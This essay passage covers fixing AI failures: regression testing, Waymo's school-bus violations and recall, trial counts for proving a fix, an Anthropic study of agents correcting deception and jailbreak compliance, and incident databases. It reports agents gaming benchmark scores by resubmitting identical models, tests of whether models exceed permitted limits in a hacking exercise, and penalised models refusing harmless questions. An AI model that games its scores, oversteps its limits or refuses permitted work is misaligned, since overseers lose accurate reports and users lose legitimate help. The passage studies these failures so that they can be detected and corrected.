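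New training data can cover variants that nobody could list in a rule, but retraining changes parameters that the model also uses for other inputs. Suppose a model fails on 100 inputs in a million. Retraining corrects 90 of them but breaks one in 2,000 of the rest, which adds about 500 new failures. A developer who reruns only the original 100 sees 90% fewer failures, although the total has risen from 100 to about 510. Overall accuracy falls only from 99.99% to 99.95%. Developers therefore keep their old test cases and rerun all of them after each change, a practice called regression testing. In Waymo's August release, a similar problem affected a whole system when a change to prediction disrupted a feature that had worked before.

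Changing the training objective to correct one behaviour can also change others. If developers set a large enough penalty for passing a school bus, the car will stop for the bus, but it may also stop behind an empty one parked for the night. A language model that is heavily penalised for harmful answers may begin to refuse harmless questions.

Narrowing the domain of use, like narrowing an agent's permissions, does not require knowing the cause, but the system must detect when it is about to leave the domain. Narrowing the domain reduces service and leaves the fault in the software. Waymo accepted both drawbacks when it stopped freeway trips because of construction zones.

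Waymo did not do the same for school buses. In November 2025 the Austin district asked it to stop operating while school buses were running. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to ask whether it had stopped or planned to. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo refused, and it maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman argues that Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from the operational design domain early on. The cars could avoid known stops at the scheduled times, or treat every stopped school bus as if children were boarding. This seems right to me, because school buses follow a published timetable, unlike most corner cases, and a pause of a few hours on school days would have disrupted service less than the later halt to freeway trips.

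### From one incident to a class of tests

If engineers turn an incident into a single test, the next version may pass that test and fail on a near copy. They need to work out which details mattered. On 12 January the Waymo was travelling towards the bus on an undivided road, on a clear, dry morning, while other drivers went past. Two days later, another Waymo passed a bus of a different make on a special-needs route. Nobody knows in advance which of the details from 12 January contributed, so the tests should vary all of them, along with the type of bus, the number of lanes and the remote assistant's answer. Seven such features with two values each give 128 scenes, few enough to simulate all of them many times.

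The tests also need cases in which the opposite behaviour is right. If they include no parked bus with its lights off, a car that refuses to pass any bus would get full marks. Withholding some scenes from the engineers who write the correction also helps, because they cannot tune the correction to scenes they have not seen.

Anthropic similarly added tests aimed at the behaviour itself after its incidents, which it had not expected from its pre-release checks. One is a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up that the model cannot solve within its permitted limits, so the test measures whether a model goes beyond those limits when it has no legitimate way to succeed. A method that Anthropic calls abstractive red-teaming looks for categories of user requests that reliably lead a model to act out of character. It could help a team that has one bad answer find other requests that produce the same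 fault.

### How many clean trials

By the rule of three, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 47,000. Only relevant trials count. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA (2025), and the company reports "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week. If that means 3,000, the cars encounter a school bus about once every 670 miles. At that rate, 30,000 miles without a failure include only about 45 relevant trials, and the fleet needs ten weeks to reach 30,000 encounters.

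Showing that a correction has helped at all takes far fewer trials. If the old version failed once in 1,000 encounters, about 3,000 encounters without a failure are enough to show that the new version fails less often, but not that it is safe enough. Engineers should also run the old version on the same tests, because a test that the faulty version passes cannot detect the fault.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a correction works when engineers have tried several corrections. A correction that leaves a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing 30,000 trials without a failure. If engineers try 14 such corrections, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. They should therefore test any correction that passes again on new trials.

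### What happened after Waymo's fix

Waymo finished installing the corrected software on 17 November 2025. CBS News reports that Waymo had received at least four more violations by 23 January 2026. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the remedy was adequate. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the remedy was complete.

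That statement shows that the correction did not end the problem, but the correction may still have reduced it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months, and the period from the fix to March 2026 was longer. If there were 12 violations in those two months and 16 (an invented figure) in the next four, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by a third. To judge the correction, regulators need the number of encounters in each period as well as the number of violations.

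Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. About 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and the start of the query. At 3,000 encounters a week, that makes 60,000 encounters without a citation, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 20,000. But a citation usually requires a camera on the bus and a district that acts on the pictures. If only a tenth of the encounters could have led to one, the bound is 1 in 2,000. In October 2025, NHTSA considered it highly likely that there had been earlier incidents it did not know about.

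Comparisons with human drivers also depend on the number of encounters with buses. Koopman compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, with roughly 1% for human drivers. But a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car, and meeting more buses could account for much of this difference. Supporting Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers also requires the number of violations per encounter.

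No regulator has yet explained the violations that followed the fix. NHTSA's query is meant to determine their causes, and the NTSB's investigation could last until early 2027.

### Letting AI agents look for the correction

Much of the work of correcting a language model is trying one training method after another, and AI agents can now do part of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could correct ten known kinds of bad behaviour. These included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and obeying jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

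Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. Then it tried again. For each benchmark, the result was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

c = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

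The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares (the k-th root of the product of k values). If a method achieves 80% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero. Agents therefore could not score well if they neglected one benchmark.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. This is good evidence for testing a correction on a varied class of cases. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported in March that an automated agent reduced several kinds of failure.

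According to Anthropic's summary of the August study, the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement on deception, while human researchers achieved 20%. The test conditions favoured the agents, whose figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing results. Chen and colleagues do not treat the two figures as directly comparable.

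The researchers also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score through random variation. One such rerun reached the top three in its group, but none of the methods reported in the study came from the cheating attempts. Human engineers can make the same mistake by accident when they rerun a test until it passes.

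The study's check for side effects is fairly lenient. It disqualified a method only if the new model's 95% confidence interval on a test of general ability lay entirely below the original model's. With an accuracy near 60% and 500 questions (my assumption), each interval extends about four percentage points either way, so a loss of eight points could pass. The tests covered mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, so a method could have damaged other abilities unnoticed.

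In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. Sonnet 5 had been selecting data for high scores on this audit, so the result may overstate how well its method works.

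For incident response, the main limit is that the agents need a benchmark before they can start, but an organisation often has only one or two examples of a new failure. Chen and colleagues describe new and rare failures as an unsolved problem, and suggest software that would build a realistic test from a few transcripts. They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a related concern. When research results are hard to judge, people and agents may overlook the same systematic errors, and developers may then trust a correction that has failed. Benchmarks reduce this danger only as far as they measure the behaviour that matters.

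### What other organisations can learn

Airlines learn from one another's accidents because specialist investigators publish detailed findings. The AI Incident Database follows this model but has no investigators of its own. Anyone can submit a published report through a web form, and editors review it and group it with others about the same event. The database accepts reports of alleged harms and near harms. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database as of March 2025. The OECD's AI incident monitor also relies on news articles, but uses software to find and sort them.

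Press reports are a selective record. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial events, almost all the reports in the database are in English, and a few people have submitted hundreds of them. The reports also rarely explain a failure well enough for another developer to avoid it. Richards and colleagues mention an exception, a 2022 study that identified 24 sources of risk from accounts of the fatal crash in Tempe. This was possible because official investigators had published the technical details.

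Neither collection counts how often people use a system without an incident. The AI Incident Database contains 41 Tesla crashes in one category alone, but that count is weak evidence of how dangerous the cars are. Suppose one company's cars have 40 recorded crashes in 4 billion miles and another's have 4 in 40 million. The second company has fewer crashes but ten times the crash rate. The databases are still useful for finding kinds of failure that a company has not tested for.

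The database's editors hoped that companies would supply the missing details, and in 2023 began to tag official responses. Richards and colleagues read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents with at least one tagged response. Of the 163 tagged reports, only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The others mostly recorded the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers, or quoted what a company had told a journalist who asked. Even the five statements contained almost nothing about what the company had learned. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release in 2016.

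Knowing who was responsible for an incident did not make a response more likely. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Nobody knew who had developed or deployed it in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a response. Most of these unattributed incidents involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or recordings. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a school in New Jersey, parents organised, the police investigated and lawmakers proposed new rules. Richards and colleagues think people reacted this way partly because they had no one to hold responsible.

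Few of the tagged reports came from the companies responsible, so these percentages mainly measure public reaction. Only a handful of cases show what makes companies respond. When a large technology company's own system had harmed users, the company tended to engage seriously only if a regulator or an existing law forced it to. Organisations that were harmed seemed to get a more serious response. Microsoft answered the Tay affair with a blog post, but in a case where it had harmed an organisation, it opened an official inquiry within a month. The two incidents differ in other ways, and Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

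The school-bus case is consistent with legal pressure playing a role in disclosure. American law required Waymo to file a recall report, which names the software release, describes how the failure arose and dates each step of the correction. Another robotaxi company could use the report to check whether its own software ever determines that a car is blocking a school bus. It would learn less about the violations after the fix, because Waymo has filed no comparable explanation for them.
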